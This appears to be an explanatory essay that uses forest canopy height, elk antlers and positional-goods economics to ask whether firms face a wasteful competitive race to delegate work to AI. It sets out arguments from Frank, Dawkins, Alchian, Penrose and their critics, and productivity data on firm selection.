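# Tree height, antlers and the race to delegate to AI: how far the comparison holds

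## What a race for relative position is

Trees in a forest compete for sunlight. A tree that grows taller than its neighbour gains light that the neighbour loses, because its leaves shade the leaves beneath them. A tree alone in a field has no such reason to be tall. The biologist Richard Dawkins points out in *The Greatest Show on Earth* (2009) that its trunk could shrink until the crown lay on the ground, and the leaves would catch as much sun with far less wood. Dawkins describes the forest canopy as a meadow raised on stilts. It gathers solar energy at much the same rate as a grassland, but a substantial part of that energy goes into growing the trunks that hold it up.

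A tree has to build and maintain its trunk, and whatever it puts into the trunk it cannot put into leaves or fruit. Falster and Westoby (2003), in *Plant height and evolutionary games*, count both building and maintenance among the drawbacks of height. Poorter, Jagodzinski and colleagues (2015), in *How does biomass distribution change with size and differ among species?*, compiled about 11,000 records of leaf, stem and root mass from some 1,200 species. In small plants, leaf mass and stem mass increase in proportion. Among the largest trees, leaf mass rises only as the 0.6 power of stem mass, so a tree with twice the stem mass typically has about 50% more leaf mass. Stems also carry water and nutrients, so not all of that wood is due to competition.

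How much extra light a tree gets from its trunk depends on the height of its neighbours. Dawkins imagines a forest in which every tree stops at 10 feet. A mutant that reaches 11 feet gains more energy from the extra light than it uses to grow the extra foot of trunk, so its descendants, which inherit the tendency, spread. Once the whole forest is 11 feet tall, every tree has to grow the additional foot, but none gets more light than it had at 10. A tree that grows to 12 feet then has the same advantage, and the forest keeps getting taller until another foot would take more energy than the extra light would provide. Farrior (2014), in *Competitive optimization models, attempting to understand the diversity of life*, puts the general point in terms of resources: the total supply has not changed, so taller plants lose their advantage as they take over, but they still have to use resources on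 their extra height.

The other standard example is the antlers of stags, which they use against each other. Writers on economics and AI have applied the idea to companies. If each firm hands work to AI because its rivals do, they might all suffer the drawbacks of the change without any of them getting ahead.

### Position and cost

In positional competition, a competitor's gain depends on its standing relative to rivals as well as its own level. The word "positional" comes from Fred Hirsch, who applied it to goods in 1976. The economist Robert Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, explains the idea with two imaginary choices. Most people would rather live in a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000 than in a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000. But most would rather have four weeks of holiday where others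 have six than two weeks where others have one. Rank matters much more for houses than for holidays, so Frank expects people to spend too much on houses at the expense of holidays.

The difference between the two goods drives the race. Frank compares it with two rival nations that divide their resources between weapons and domestic consumption. Each cares more about being outgunned than about being out-consumed, so both keep arming and neither becomes safer. If relative standing counted equally in both domains, the pain of consuming less than the rival would exactly offset the appeal of having more weapons, and no race would start. A race therefore needs a prize that depends on rank and an absolute cost, meaning one that a competitor bears in full whatever its rivals do. A trunk of a given height, for example, takes as much wood in a low forest as in a high one.

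People applied this comparison to companies well before they applied it to AI. A Macmillan economics textbook compares forest trees to Coke and Pepsi, which have spent billions trying to persuade buyers that their own brand is better.

### Two trees and ten units of light

In a simple game that models this race, two neighbouring trees compete for ten units of light. Each tree can be short or tall. Growing a tall trunk uses three units, and growing a short one uses none. Trees of equal height split the light evenly, but if one is taller, it takes all the light. The table shows how many units one tree has left after growing its trunk.

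| | Neighbour short | Neighbour tall |
|---|---|---|
| **This tree short** | 5 | 0 |
| **This tree tall** | 10 − 3 = 7 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

Beside a short neighbour, a tall tree ends with seven units and a short one with five. Beside a tall neighbour, a tall tree ends with two and a short one with nothing. A tree does better by growing tall in either case, so both grow tall, and each ends with two units instead of the five it would have had if both had stayed short. The pair still catches ten units of light, so the three units each tree loses all go into growing its trunk.

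Real shade is rarely total, but the result doesn't require total shade. Let the taller tree take *L* of the ten units. A tree with a short neighbour does better by growing tall if *L* − 3 is more than 5, and a tree with a tall neighbour does better by growing tall if 2 is more than 10 − *L*. Both conditions reduce to *L* > 8. If the taller tree took only seven units, it would end with four, less than the five it gets by staying short, so neither tree would grow tall. The race therefore depends on a strong asymmetry of competition, which is biologists' term for the degree to which the larger competitor takes more than its proportional share.

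Trees don't choose their heights, so the rows of the table stand for inherited tendencies, and natural selection takes the place of a player's reasoning. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) links the two through the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), a trait value that, once common, no rare alternative can beat. If E(A, B) is the payoff to trait A against trait B, then A is an ESS when, for every alternative B, either E(A, A) is greater than E(B, A), or the two are equal and E(A, B) is greater than E(B, B). Without the second condition, B could become more common by chance and still do at least as well as A when its carriers often met one another. Tallness is an ESS because, among tall trees, a tall tree gets 2 and a short one gets 0. Shortness is not, because a tall mutant among short trees gets 7 while the short trees get 5.

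The group optimum is the trait value that would give the competitors the highest average payoff if all of them adopted it. In this game it is shortness, which gives each competitor five units. An ESS can be close to the group optimum, so a stable trait is not necessarily wasteful. Maynard Smith and Price devised the concept of an ESS to explain restraint, such as why mule deer bucks crash their antlers together furiously but do not attack a rival that has turned its flank. In their computer contests, animals that always fought to injure lost 19.5 points on average when they met each other. Animals that fought by convention and escalated only in reply gained 29 on average when they met each other, and none of the other strategies did better against them.

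Biologists measure such payoffs as fitness. An organism's absolute fitness is the number of surviving offspring it leaves, and its relative fitness compares that number with the number its rivals leave. Suppose a large forest is made up of such pairs, and each unit in the table yields one surviving seedling. While every tree is short, each leaves five seedlings. A lone tall mutant leaves seven, so its relative fitness is about 7/5, or 1.4, and selection favours it. Once every tree is tall, each leaves two, and relative fitness is back at 1, as it was when all were short. Relative fitness alone therefore doesn't show the fall from five seedlings to two.

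Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026) describe the same gap in population models in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*. Modellers who assign only relative fitness must set the population size independently, and it then stays the same however badly the organisms do. They also note that crowding limits every real population. In a full forest, the loss could therefore well appear as fewer seeds before it appeared as fewer trees. This doesn't settle whether such losses can lead to extinction.

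### Rivals and enemies

Biologists also use "arms race" for contests quite unlike the one between two trees. Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, classify these races by whether the contestants belong to the same species and by whether the race is symmetric, with both sides after the same thing, or asymmetric. Cuckoos and the birds whose nests they use are in an asymmetric race between species, as are cheetahs and gazelles. A queen ant and her workers are in an asymmetric race within one species, because their interests diverge over which offspring to invest in. Males that compete for mates are in a symmetric race within one species.

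In a race between predator and prey, one side can pull ahead. Dawkins and Krebs suggest that the lineage under stronger selection may out-evolve the other. They call this the life-dinner principle, because the prey runs for its life and the predator only for a meal. Rivals within a species cannot escape one another in this way, because the winning genes spread through the population and the next generation of rivals inherits them. Both races can take place in the same chase. Dawkins remarks that a gazelle may gain more from outrunning the slowest member of the herd than from outrunning the cheetah.

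Forests fit this classification awkwardly. Neighbouring trees often belong to different species, and Dawkins and Krebs thought symmetric races between species unlikely to matter much, because competing species tend to diverge instead of escalating. Thirty years later Dawkins described such a race among tree species that all need a place in the canopy. For the comparison with companies, whether rivals compete for the same thing matters more than whether they belong to the same species. Firms in one market compete for the same customers, as trees compete for the same light, whereas a bank and the fraudsters who attack it are closer to gazelle and cheetah. This report covers arms races among members of one species or among firms in one market.

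### Delegating to AI

*Delegation* means more than using a tool. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation to AI agents (programs that carry out open-ended tasks on a user's behalf) as the transfer of authority to execute a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also includes responsibility and accountability for the result, and treats autonomy as a matter of degree. A request can prescribe the steps or leave the agent free to pursue sub-goals without asking permission. An accountant who has AI check a spreadsheet has delegated very little, whereas a lender whose software approves loans without any employee looking at them has delegated the decision to lend.

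In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary, and predicted that "within the next year, the majority of companies will reach the same conclusion". *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites the cuts as a sign that firms are heading into an automation race.

The episode is evidence of delegation but not, by itself, of a race. In a delegation race, firms hand more work or decisions to AI because their rivals do. Other companies might follow Block simply because the software has become good and cheap, in which case they would have done the same if Block had never existed. In a race, a competitor that prefers to keep its staff might find Block undercutting its fees and replace people with AI to win its customers back. If this works, both firms return to their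 original market shares, and each has taken on whatever risks and losses come with the change.

### What has to match

The comparison between forest and market holds only under three conditions. What a competitor gains must depend mostly on its position relative to its rivals, the resources it uses must not depend mostly on that position, and the competitors must have no way to agree to stop. Changing the numbers in the two-tree game shows how much each condition matters.

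Suppose two tall trees caught 18 units of light between them instead of ten. Each would end with 9 − 3 = 6, more than the five it had when short, so growing the trunks would benefit both. They would break even at 16 units. Sunlight over a patch of forest is close to fixed, but a market can grow. A firm that uses AI to take customers from a rival increases its share of the market, while one that uses it to sell something people could not previously afford adds to the total. Most real uses probably do some of both, and the comparison weakens as the second effect grows. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model the competition for share. In their model, each firm expects more productive AI to win it market share, but those gains disappear when all firms adopt it equally.

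It is harder to find a match for the wood that height requires. A taller tree always needs more of it, whereas a firm usually hands work to AI to spend less. If height saved a tree one unit instead of using up three, two tall trees would end with six units each and nobody would call the race wasteful. The comparison therefore holds only if firms suffer a loss that grows with delegation and outweighs the saving. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose lost demand, since workers who lose their wages buy less. But a tree supplies all the wood for its own trunk, while in their model a firm loses only a fraction of the demand that its layoffs destroy, and its rivals lose the rest.

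A penalty of more than two units on tall trunks would keep both trees short, because it would cut the payoff from overtopping a short neighbour from seven units to less than five. Nothing in a forest can impose such a penalty, but people can, though Dawkins observes that even they find mutual restraint difficult. At a racecourse, one spectator stands up for a better view, those behind have to stand as well, and soon the whole crowd is standing and sees no better than before. Firms can talk to one another, sign contracts and be held to the law. Talk alone would not be enough in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, where automating is more profitable for each firm whatever the others do, so every firm has a reason to break a promise of restraint.

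## The view that forests and antlers are a warning

Frank thinks markets need enforced restraint far more often than most economists do. *The Darwin Economy* (2011) makes his fullest case for this, and it begins with what Adam Smith got right. A business that finds a cheaper way to make something hopes to take sales from its rivals, and for a while it does. Then the rivals copy the method, and the lasting gain goes to customers, who get better products at lower prices. Frank sees the same pattern in hawks. A mutation for sharper sight helped the first hawk that carried it to catch more prey. Once all hawks had the mutation, none had an edge over the others, but they were all better hunters.

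Frank uses antlers as an example of competition that goes wrong. A bull elk mates with several cows if it can, which leaves other bulls with none, so the bulls fight. The bull with larger antlers often wins, and antlers now commonly span more than four feet and weigh more than 40 pounds. Frank said in PBS NewsHour's *Was Charles Darwin the Father of Economics as Well?* that when wolves chase a bull into dense woodland, it has "nowhere to turn".

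If every bull elk's antlers shrank by half, their relative sizes would stay the same, so the same bulls would win fights and all of them would find it easier to escape wolves. But a bull that alone had small antlers would lose its fights and leave no calves. As a result, "life is more miserable for bull elk as a group", according to the book quoted in Slate's *Libertarians with Antlers* (2011). This argument assumes that antlers are a handicap against wolves, but Metz and colleagues (2018) found that wolves in northern Yellowstone preferentially killed bulls that had already shed theirs.

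One reply is that natural selection limits antler size, since antlers that lose a bull more offspring than they gain him would not spread. Frank agrees that there is a limit, and in a 2015 interview with the biologist David Sloan Wilson, *Sorry Adam Smith, the Father of Economics is Charles Darwin. Here's Why*, he points out that antlers are four feet wide and not forty. But he sees "no presumption whatsoever" that this limit is the best one for the bulls. Selection stops favoring larger antlers when a further increase would lose a bull as many offspring as it gained him. Some of those extra offspring come from matings taken from other bulls, so they are no gain to bulls as a group.

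The two-tree game also shows that the race has a limit. When both trees are tall, each has two units left. If they could also grow a giant trunk, which uses nine units, a tree that grew one beside a tall neighbour would take all ten units but have only one left, so neither tree would do it. Each tree still ends up with three fewer units than if both had stayed short.

### From antlers to weddings

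Robert H. Frank's usual example from working life is an interview for a job in investment banking. If the other candidates wear $500 suits, he writes in *The Darwin Economy* (2011), one who wears a $2,000 suit is more likely to get a callback. If they all buy $2,000 suits, nobody's chances change, but nobody has a reason to regret the purchase. Shop signs work the same way. Drivers notice a sign that stands out from those around it, so businesses along the road south out of Ithaca, New York, have put up taller, brighter and uglier ones.

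Frank extends this to much of what households buy. The average American wedding cost $11,000 in 1980, in 2015 dollars, and $31,000 in 2014. Frank thinks this happened because most income growth since 1980 went to people at the top, who spent more on everything. That raised the standard for people just below them, who attend the same weddings, and so on down to families whose incomes had hardly grown. He calls this an expenditure cascade and says it is the only cogent explanation, which seems too strong for a trend that could have several causes. Comparisons between places are better evidence. Frank reported in 2005 that US counties with more unequal earnings also had higher house prices, longer commutes and more personal bankruptcies. A cascade would produce those links, but they don't prove that one occurred.

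As a remedy, Frank proposes replacing the income tax with a steeply progressive tax on consumption. Households would report their income and savings, and pay tax on the difference after a standard deduction of perhaps $30,000 for a family of four. A family that size earning $120,000 and saving $20,000 would pay tax on $70,000. Rates would start low, but he suggests that a household already spending $2 million a year might pay 100% on each additional dollar, so a $100,000 wedding would cost it $200,000.

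Frank's equivalent of trimming every pair of antlers is a tax that leaves everyone with less to spend. He told Wilson that one person having less money is very different from everyone having less. A family whose income falls loses the house it wanted to a higher bidder. If a tax leaves all the bidders with less, the same family gets the house at a lower price, and the money saved can go into investment or road repairs.

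Frank's remedy is harder to apply to AI than his diagnosis. A tax on household consumption would not apply to a firm that replaced its staff with software. Of these examples, shop signs are the closest to a race between firms, and for them Frank favours local limits on sign size instead of a tax.

### Forests, palms and Moloch

Dawkins makes a similar argument that doesn't involve mates or fighting. He uses his imaginary 10-foot forest, the "Forest of Friendship", to contrast a planned economy with an evolved one. A planner who wanted to capture sunlight efficiently would have no tall trees, so by that standard trunks are "standing monuments to futile competition". The contrast lets us measure the waste as the difference between the resources the trees use and those a planner would have them use. Dawkins remarks that ideas of futility and waste occur to people because they can consider the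 whole ecosystem, while selection acts on the advantages and disadvantages to each tree.

The forest example also appears in arguments about economics. Farnam Street's *What Competition in Nature Should Teach Us about Markets* (2012) quotes a writer who uses it to dispute the belief that competition creates efficiency as if by a law of nature. The writer says that "nature itself teaches a different lesson".

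Kevin Simler's *Parable of the Redwoods*, published on the blog Melting Asphalt in 2015, adds a way to recognise a race after the rivals have gone. In Colombia's Cocora Valley, wax palms tower over open fields. A shorter palm that put more energy into reproduction ought to do better there, so Simler infers that the species evolved in dense forest. His rule of thumb is that a tall organism probably had tall neighbours in its evolutionary past. He also notes that the tallest redwood, at 115 metres, is close to the height at which water can no longer reach the top leaves, so competition has apparently pushed the species almost to its physical limit.

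Simler applies the parable to human intelligence, which he thinks grew because people in bands of 20 to 50 had to outwit one another. He doesn't apply it to firms. Intelligence is also an awkward example to use as a warning, because even if rivalry produced it, it has proved useful for much besides beating rivals. That makes it more like the hawk's eyesight than the elk's antlers.

*Why Trees Are Tall*, an essay that builds on Simler's, offers a guess about why a tree with no neighbours keeps growing anyway. Let *d* be the time before a neighbour appears, *E*s the energy the tree would save per unit of time by not growing, *E*g the light it will collect over its life if it never stops, and *E*a the light it will collect if it pauses during *d*. Pausing is a mistake when

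*d* × *E*s < *E*g − *E*a

or, in words, when the energy saved is less than the light lost by giving up a head start. A tree that is likely to have company soon should therefore grow as if the company had already arrived. The same reasoning would lead a firm to adopt AI before any of its rivals had.

The essay also explains why a pact among trees to limit their height would fail even if trees could enforce it. Some plants release toxins that harm their neighbours, so trees could in principle stop at 20 metres and poison any neighbour that grew taller. But a tree that stopped at 20 metres and made no poison would save energy and escape punishment, so its descendants would replace the poisoners, and taller trees would then spread again. The pact could last only if the trees also punished neighbours that failed to punish, and it is hard to see how a tree could detect which of its neighbours was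 poisoning which. People do something like this when they prosecute those who won't pay the taxes that fund the police.

Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" gives the most general version of the warning. Moloch is the god of child sacrifice who appears in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, and Alexander uses the name for any competition in which a competitor can gain an edge by giving up something of value. Those who give it up do better, and the rest have to do the same or drop out. In the end everyone has the same relative standing as before, but what they gave up is gone. His examples range from military budgets to families who need a second income to outbid each other for houses near good schools.

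Frank and Dawkins each describe a race along one dimension. In Alexander's account, the process starts again whenever competitors find something else to sacrifice, so he has to explain why life is not already much worse. He gives four reasons: resources are sometimes plentiful, bodies have physical limits, businesses have to satisfy customers and workers, and people can coordinate, usually through governments. He expects technology to weaken the first three and thinks coordination will probably not be enough.

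Alexander brings AI into his argument with the example of a coffee plantation in Ethiopia. However fierce the competition, the owner must keep quality high enough to retain customers and wages high enough to retain pickers. If someone invents a robot that picks coffee better and more cheaply, the owner no longer needs the pickers, and competition no longer protects them. This is a serious worry, but it differs from Frank's. The pickers lose, but nothing in the example makes the competing plantations worse off, whereas the competing elk do end up worse off. Alexander's remedy is also far more drastic than a tax. He hopes for a superhuman AI that shares human values and is powerful enough to end such competition.

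### The argument in steps

None of these writers states the whole argument about firms and AI. Assembled from their work, it has seven premises and a conclusion.

1. Biological: the benefit of some traits, such as height or antlers, depends mostly on how an organism compares with its rivals.
2. Biological: the organism pays the full cost of the trait whatever its rivals do.
3. Biological: selection therefore pushes the trait past the group optimum, and the point at which it stops need not be good for the competitors.
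4. Economic: some spending by people and businesses has the same structure, so that much of it cancels out.
5. Economic: anyone who holds back alone loses ground, and a promise to hold back together fails unless someone enforces it.
6. About AI: what a firm gains by handing work or decisions to AI depends mostly on how far its rivals have done the same.
7. About AI: delegation also costs each firm something whatever its rivals do, and this cost is larger than the saving.
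8. Conclusion: firms will delegate more than is good for them jointly, and without an enforced limit they can all end up worse off.

The argument starts with biology but depends more on its claims about markets and AI. If those claims are true, the conclusion follows even if trees are tall for some other reason. It fails if AI saves every firm more than it costs, however wasteful forests are. The trees and elk can still serve as an example of competitors that remain in a wasteful state for a very long time although none of them has made a mistake. Anyone who believes that competition always eliminates waste has to account for that example. Frank attributes to the libertarian economist Donald Boudreaux another objection that does not dispute the biology, which is that people may be jealous of a neighbour's better house, but economic policy should not rest on such feelings.

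### Who applies it to AI

By 2023, people were already claiming that competition forces delegation to AI. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks expects that as AIs become necessary for staying competitive, they "will begin to make important decisions with very little oversight". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes the same pressure as an evolutionary trend, though its main concern there is selection among the AIs themselves.

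Unpopular Front's *Marx Keynes and AI*, a 2026 commentary, borrows the term "competitively coerced investment" for spending that a company may think unwise but is afraid to leave to its rivals. Such a race is "rational for each participant and destructive for the group". Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model of layoffs describes the same kind of race.

Investment comes closest to the forest. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) models institutions that compete for alpha, the return an investor earns above that of the market. Investors as a group cannot beat the market, so one institution's alpha comes at the expense of others. When few institutions use AI, it gives them an advantage because its signals are more precise than human judgement. Those signals resemble one another, so the advantage shrinks as more institutions adopt AI. In the model, each institution keeps increasing its spending on AI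 even though net alpha stays at zero, because any that stopped upgrading would fall behind. Two causes with no obvious counterpart in trees also push adoption beyond what is best for society. Managers worry about their careers, and no single institution bears the risks to the financial system.

*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) models the market for research assistants who hope to enter doctoral programmes, and its argument is almost the same as Frank's about interview suits. When a professor adopts AI, an assistant has more output to show admissions committees, which makes every other assistant look weaker. The other professors then adopt it too, and competition uses up the benefit. Because the technology does make people more productive, they miss out on a gain they might have enjoyed, whereas a bull elk with huge antlers has lost something it once had.

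*Cognitive Debt* (2026) comes closest to describing the kind of loss that the argument needs. In its model, people who let AI do their thinking get less practice, and society gradually loses its ability to check what AI produces. They would all prefer a world that used AI less, but each has an incentive to keep using it heavily to avoid a penalty for falling short of a benchmark. The lost skill is only partly like the wood in a trunk, because each person considers what the skill would have been worth to them later, but not its value to everyone else who relied on it to catch errors or train newcomers.

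## The view that firms are not like organisms

In his Slate review of *The Darwin Economy*, John Whitfield accepts much of Frank's economics but rejects the biology behind it. Frank contrasts a bull elk's antlers with a gazelle's speed, which he thinks benefits both the individual and the species. Whitfield replies that "all evolution is positional". When some gazelles became faster, cheetahs ate the slower ones, and then cheetahs became faster too. Both now use energy on running that they could have put into offspring, and legs built for speed break more easily. He adds that Frank could just as well have swapped the examples, since male gazelles put a lot of time into fighting over mates, while few predators will risk a bull elk's antlers.

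### Antlers and running speed

Whitfield is right that a gene spreads if its carriers leave more offspring than their rivals do, whether the gene affects antlers or legs. But that is a fact about relative fitness, and Frank's distinction concerns absolute fitness.

Suppose each gazelle leaves 2 surviving young and a faster mutant leaves 2.4. Once the whole herd is fast, cheetahs catch fewer gazelles, and each gazelle leaves 2.2. Suppose also that a bull elk with larger antlers leaves 2.4 calves while other bulls leave 2. Once every bull has larger antlers, there are no more cows to mate with than before, and the extra weight reduces each bull's calves to 1.9. In both species the mutant's relative fitness starts at 1.2 and falls back to 1, but absolute fitness ends up higher among the gazelles and lower among the elk.

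Whitfield's best answer is that the gazelles' gain may not last. If cheetahs also become faster, the gazelles are back where they started, but with more fragile legs. Speed is a poor example of competition that benefits everyone, but the distinction still holds. Applying it means comparing how competitors did before any had a trait with how they do once all have it. The same comparison works for firms and AI.

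Whitfield also argues that if antlers were a burden, selection would shrink them, as it shrank the horns of bighorn sheep when trophy hunters became a danger. But as with the elk, selection may stop at a size that isn't best for the males as a group.

Whitfield's political objection is harder to answer. Frank writes as if people opposed his tax because they misunderstood competition, but Whitfield thinks many of them understand it well and expect to win. The two-tree game leaves out this possibility because its players are identical. If one tree took nine of the ten units whenever both were tall, it would end with six, more than the five it had when both were short. A firm with much better AI than its rivals could likewise prefer the race to a truce.

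### Votes, schools and helmets

Writing on Econlib in 2011, the economist David Henderson disputes the economics behind Frank's claim that a progressive consumption tax would demand "no real sacrifice" from wealthy people because they would keep their relative positions. Henderson proposes letting only wealthy people vote on the tax. If Frank is right, well over 90% of them should support it. A defeat would not fully disprove the claim, since voters can misjudge how they would feel afterwards, but it would make the claim hard to believe. The same test applies to AI. If a delegation race leaves every firm worse off, the firms' owners should welcome a limit that binds all of them.

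Frank has called school quality an inherently relative concept. Henderson replies that if that were true, a government could halve its spending on schools without harming any student. This is implausible because schools do more than rank their pupils. A place at a selective university depends on how a student compares with others, but being able to read is useful even if everyone else can read too. Few goods are purely positional, and Henderson's objection works against anyone who treats a good as if it were.

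Henderson also notes that Frank regards positional concerns as largely local, which seems to call for local remedies rather than a federal tax. For firms, the remedy would have to cover the market in which they compete. A town can restrict shop signs along one road, but a limit on AI would have to cover everyone who sells to the same customers.

In *Another Fatal Conceit*, the science writer Michael Shermer (2012) denies that the comparison supports government action at all, although he opens with a story that favours Frank's argument. In the 1980s Shermer raced bicycles and wanted to wear a helmet, but he didn't want to stand out or lose a slight competitive edge. He helped design one that looked like the flimsy leather headgear of the time, but professionals still shunned it until cycling's governing body made helmets compulsory in every race. Shermer was relieved, and he thinks everyone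 is now better off.

Shermer mainly argues that companies resemble species, most of which go extinct. Bertie Forbes listed the top 100 American corporations in 1917, and 61 of them were gone by 1987. Only 74 of the 500 companies in the original Standard & Poor's list of 1957 survived to 1997. Kodak, which once had 96% of its market, was preparing to declare bankruptcy when Shermer wrote. He concludes that competition removes failing giants without help from regulators.

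Turnover on this scale removes companies that their rivals outperform, but not a wasteful practice that all the rivals share. If every firm in an industry had the same unnecessary expense, none would lose customers over it. A firm that failed for some other reason would probably be replaced by one with the same expense.

Shermer also says that peacocks and bull elk are "doing just fine" as species. That compares them with extinct animals, whereas Frank compares elk with the same elk carrying smaller antlers. Shermer is more convincing when he quotes the biologist Jared Diamond, who told him that analogy is "dangerous guidance" and that the merits of regulation have to be judged without reference to peacocks. Diamond's caution also applies to Shermer's own comparison of companies with species.

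### Selection and decision

Economists were using such comparisons long before Frank. In *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, Levallois notes that the British economist Alfred Marshall likened the growth and decay of firms in an industry to the growth of trees in a forest. The paper is mainly about a later dispute between the economists Armen Alchian and Edith Penrose over whether natural selection can explain what firms do.

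Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, tried to explain how an economy can look well organised when nobody in it can foresee the results of a decision. He imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the cars on that road are still moving. Their drivers were lucky, though an observer might call them wise. In the same way, firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whatever their managers intended.

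In this account, a firm survives by being better than its actual competitors. Alchian remarks that a race has a winner even if all the runners loaf. In one of his examples, wages rise and every businessman says that he does not adjust his workforce. Firms that already employ fewer workers per unit of capital now have lower costs than their rivals, so they are more likely to survive. The industry ends up with fewer workers per unit of capital even if no manager decided to change anything. If AI became cheaper than staff, it could spread in the same way.

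Alchian describes this as an extreme case and doesn't deny that people plan. Penrose replied in 1952 that the comparison still leaves out the most important fact, that a firm grows because the people who run it want it to grow. Klein (2006), in *George Gilder on the Evolutionary Metaphor*, quotes her remark that nobody can explain a firm's size "except in terms of decisions taken by individual men". She thought calling an innovation a chance mutation left it unexplained.

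Levallois shows that Penrose also had a political objection. She thought biological analogies gave the growth of firms an "aura of naturalness" and drew attention away from ethics and public policy. She cited John D. Rockefeller, who compared the growth of a large business to a rose whose grower sacrifices the buds around it, and called this the working of a law of nature and of God. Describing the spread of AI as evolution invites the same objection, because it can make a decision look inevitable.

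Nicolai Foss, an economist who commented on Klein's post, thinks Penrose misunderstood what she was attacking. In his view, an evolutionary theory of an industry requires only that firms grow at different rates, so that some capabilities become more common than others. The theory is compatible with any explanation of why a particular firm grew, including its managers' plans. Penrose became less critical, telling the economist Geoffrey Hodgson late in life that she had changed her mind. Hodgson argues that Darwin's theory covers all open, complex systems, so economists who use it are not borrowing an analogy from biology.

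### What selection needs

Selection requires that competitors vary, that their differences affect survival or growth, and that successful variants spread by inheritance. Firms do vary. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, found that a British manufacturer one standard deviation above its industry's average produced more than three times as much per worker as one that was one standard deviation below.

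Inheritance is harder to find in firms, because they have no genes and few have anything like offspring, although a chain that opens a second shop modelled on the first comes close. Alchian treats imitation as the counterpart of heredity. A tree gets its genes from its parents and can't take any from a taller neighbour, so a forest becomes taller only as the descendants of short trees become fewer. A firm, however, can copy its strongest competitor, and firms that have fallen behind have the most reason to do so.

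Firms don't copy each other accurately. Alchian points out that managers often can't tell what made a rival successful, so they copy whatever the successful firms have in common. Sometimes they copy badly and hit on something better by accident. Imitation also spares them from making a decision of their own that would look inexcusable if it went wrong. A practice can therefore spread among firms without helping any of them, as long as the firms that managers admire already have it.

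Some of those firms may have been lucky. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, a hundred or so pairs would still be playing. A business that has lasted a century could have survived by chance in the same way, in which case its habits would not be worth copying.

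Firms can also plan. A species becomes taller through many small changes, and selection favours each one only if it already helps the trees that have it. A company can lose money for years on a project it expects to succeed later. It can also reverse a decision. A tree can't turn its trunk back into leaves, but a company that regrets replacing its accountants with software can hire accountants again. This may be difficult if few people have trained as accountants in the meantime, or if its rivals have used their savings to cut prices.

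The remaining requirement, differential survival, exists among firms but tends to work slowly. In a 2001 review of studies of how plants open and close, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan reported that American manufacturing plants that closed within a year accounted for about 2% of employment at the start of that year, while those that closed within ten years accounted for 28% at the start of the decade. A manager who sees a competitor succeed with new software can buy it long before either firm is in danger of closing.

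Survival also does not depend very closely on merit. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, found that among new American firms the more productive ones were more likely to survive. Being more profitable than other firms made no significant difference, which counts slightly against Alchian's view that profit is the test of survival. Together these measures explained only a modest part of the variation in exit rates.

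### Learning or replacement

Economists can estimate how much of an industry's improvement comes from firms that change and how much from firms that grow, shrink, open or close. For example, suppose two bakeries employ the same number of people. Each worker bakes 20 loaves an hour at one and 10 at the other, so the average is 15. If the better bakery expands until it employs 60% of the workers, the average rises to 16, although output per worker hasn't changed at either bakery. If the weaker bakery instead copies its rival's oven and reaches 12 loaves an hour per worker, the average also rises to 16, although each bakery still employs half the workers.

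One of the formulas that Foster and colleagues use separates these effects:

Δ*P* = Σ *s̄* Δ*p* + Σ (*p̄* − *P̄*) Δ*s* + *E*

Here *P* is the industry's productivity, *p* is a single plant's productivity and *s* is that plant's share of the industry. Δ means the change over the period, and a bar means the average of the values at the start and the end. The first sum measures improvement within plants that stay open. The second is positive when the more productive of those plants gain share from the others. *E* is the effect of entry and exit, which is positive when new plants are more productive than the industry's average or the plants that close are less productive.

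Foster and colleagues applied the formula to American manufacturing from 1977 to 1987. Improvement within plants accounted for 65% of productivity growth, shifts between continuing plants for 10%, and entry and exit for 25%. Under a second formula, which uses each plant's share at the start of the period, improvement within plants accounted for 48% and entry and exit for 26%. Another 34% came from plants that improved and expanded at the same time, which is both learning and selection, and other shifts between plants contributed −8%. The results also depend on the period. Over five-year periods, improvement within plants accounted for about half of productivity growth in downturns and about 80% in upturns under the first formula. In earlier studies of several countries, the share from improvement within plants ranged from 23% to 100%.

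In 1980 the average American steelworker worked at a mill with 7,000 employees, and by 1985 at one with 4,000. Small mills using newer technology entered the industry, but many older mills stayed open, refitted and cut their workforces. According to the second formula, improvement within mills that stayed open accounted for 93% of the industry's growth in output per hour between 1977 and 1987. A mill can therefore survive fierce competition while many of its employees lose their jobs.

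Dosi and colleagues made a similar calculation for 36,144 manufacturing firms in four countries, mostly for 2000 to 2007. They also asked how closely a firm's sales growth followed its productivity. The table gives the result for the median industry in each country.

| | France | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Productivity growth due to shifts between firms** | 10% | −1% | 6% | 9% |
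| **Variation in sales growth that productivity explains** | 19% | 18% | 14% | 15% |

Almost all of the rest of the productivity growth came from change within firms. The link between productivity and sales is also weak, and nearly all of it comes from changes in productivity. Firms that had recently become more productive tended to grow, but firms that had always been more productive than their rivals did not grow much faster than them. This fits a race in which an advantage fades unless the firm keeps adding to it. The study probably understates selection, though, because Dosi and colleagues could not measure entry and exit, had American data only for listed companies, and left out firms with fewer than 20 employees. They found stronger selection among smaller firms.

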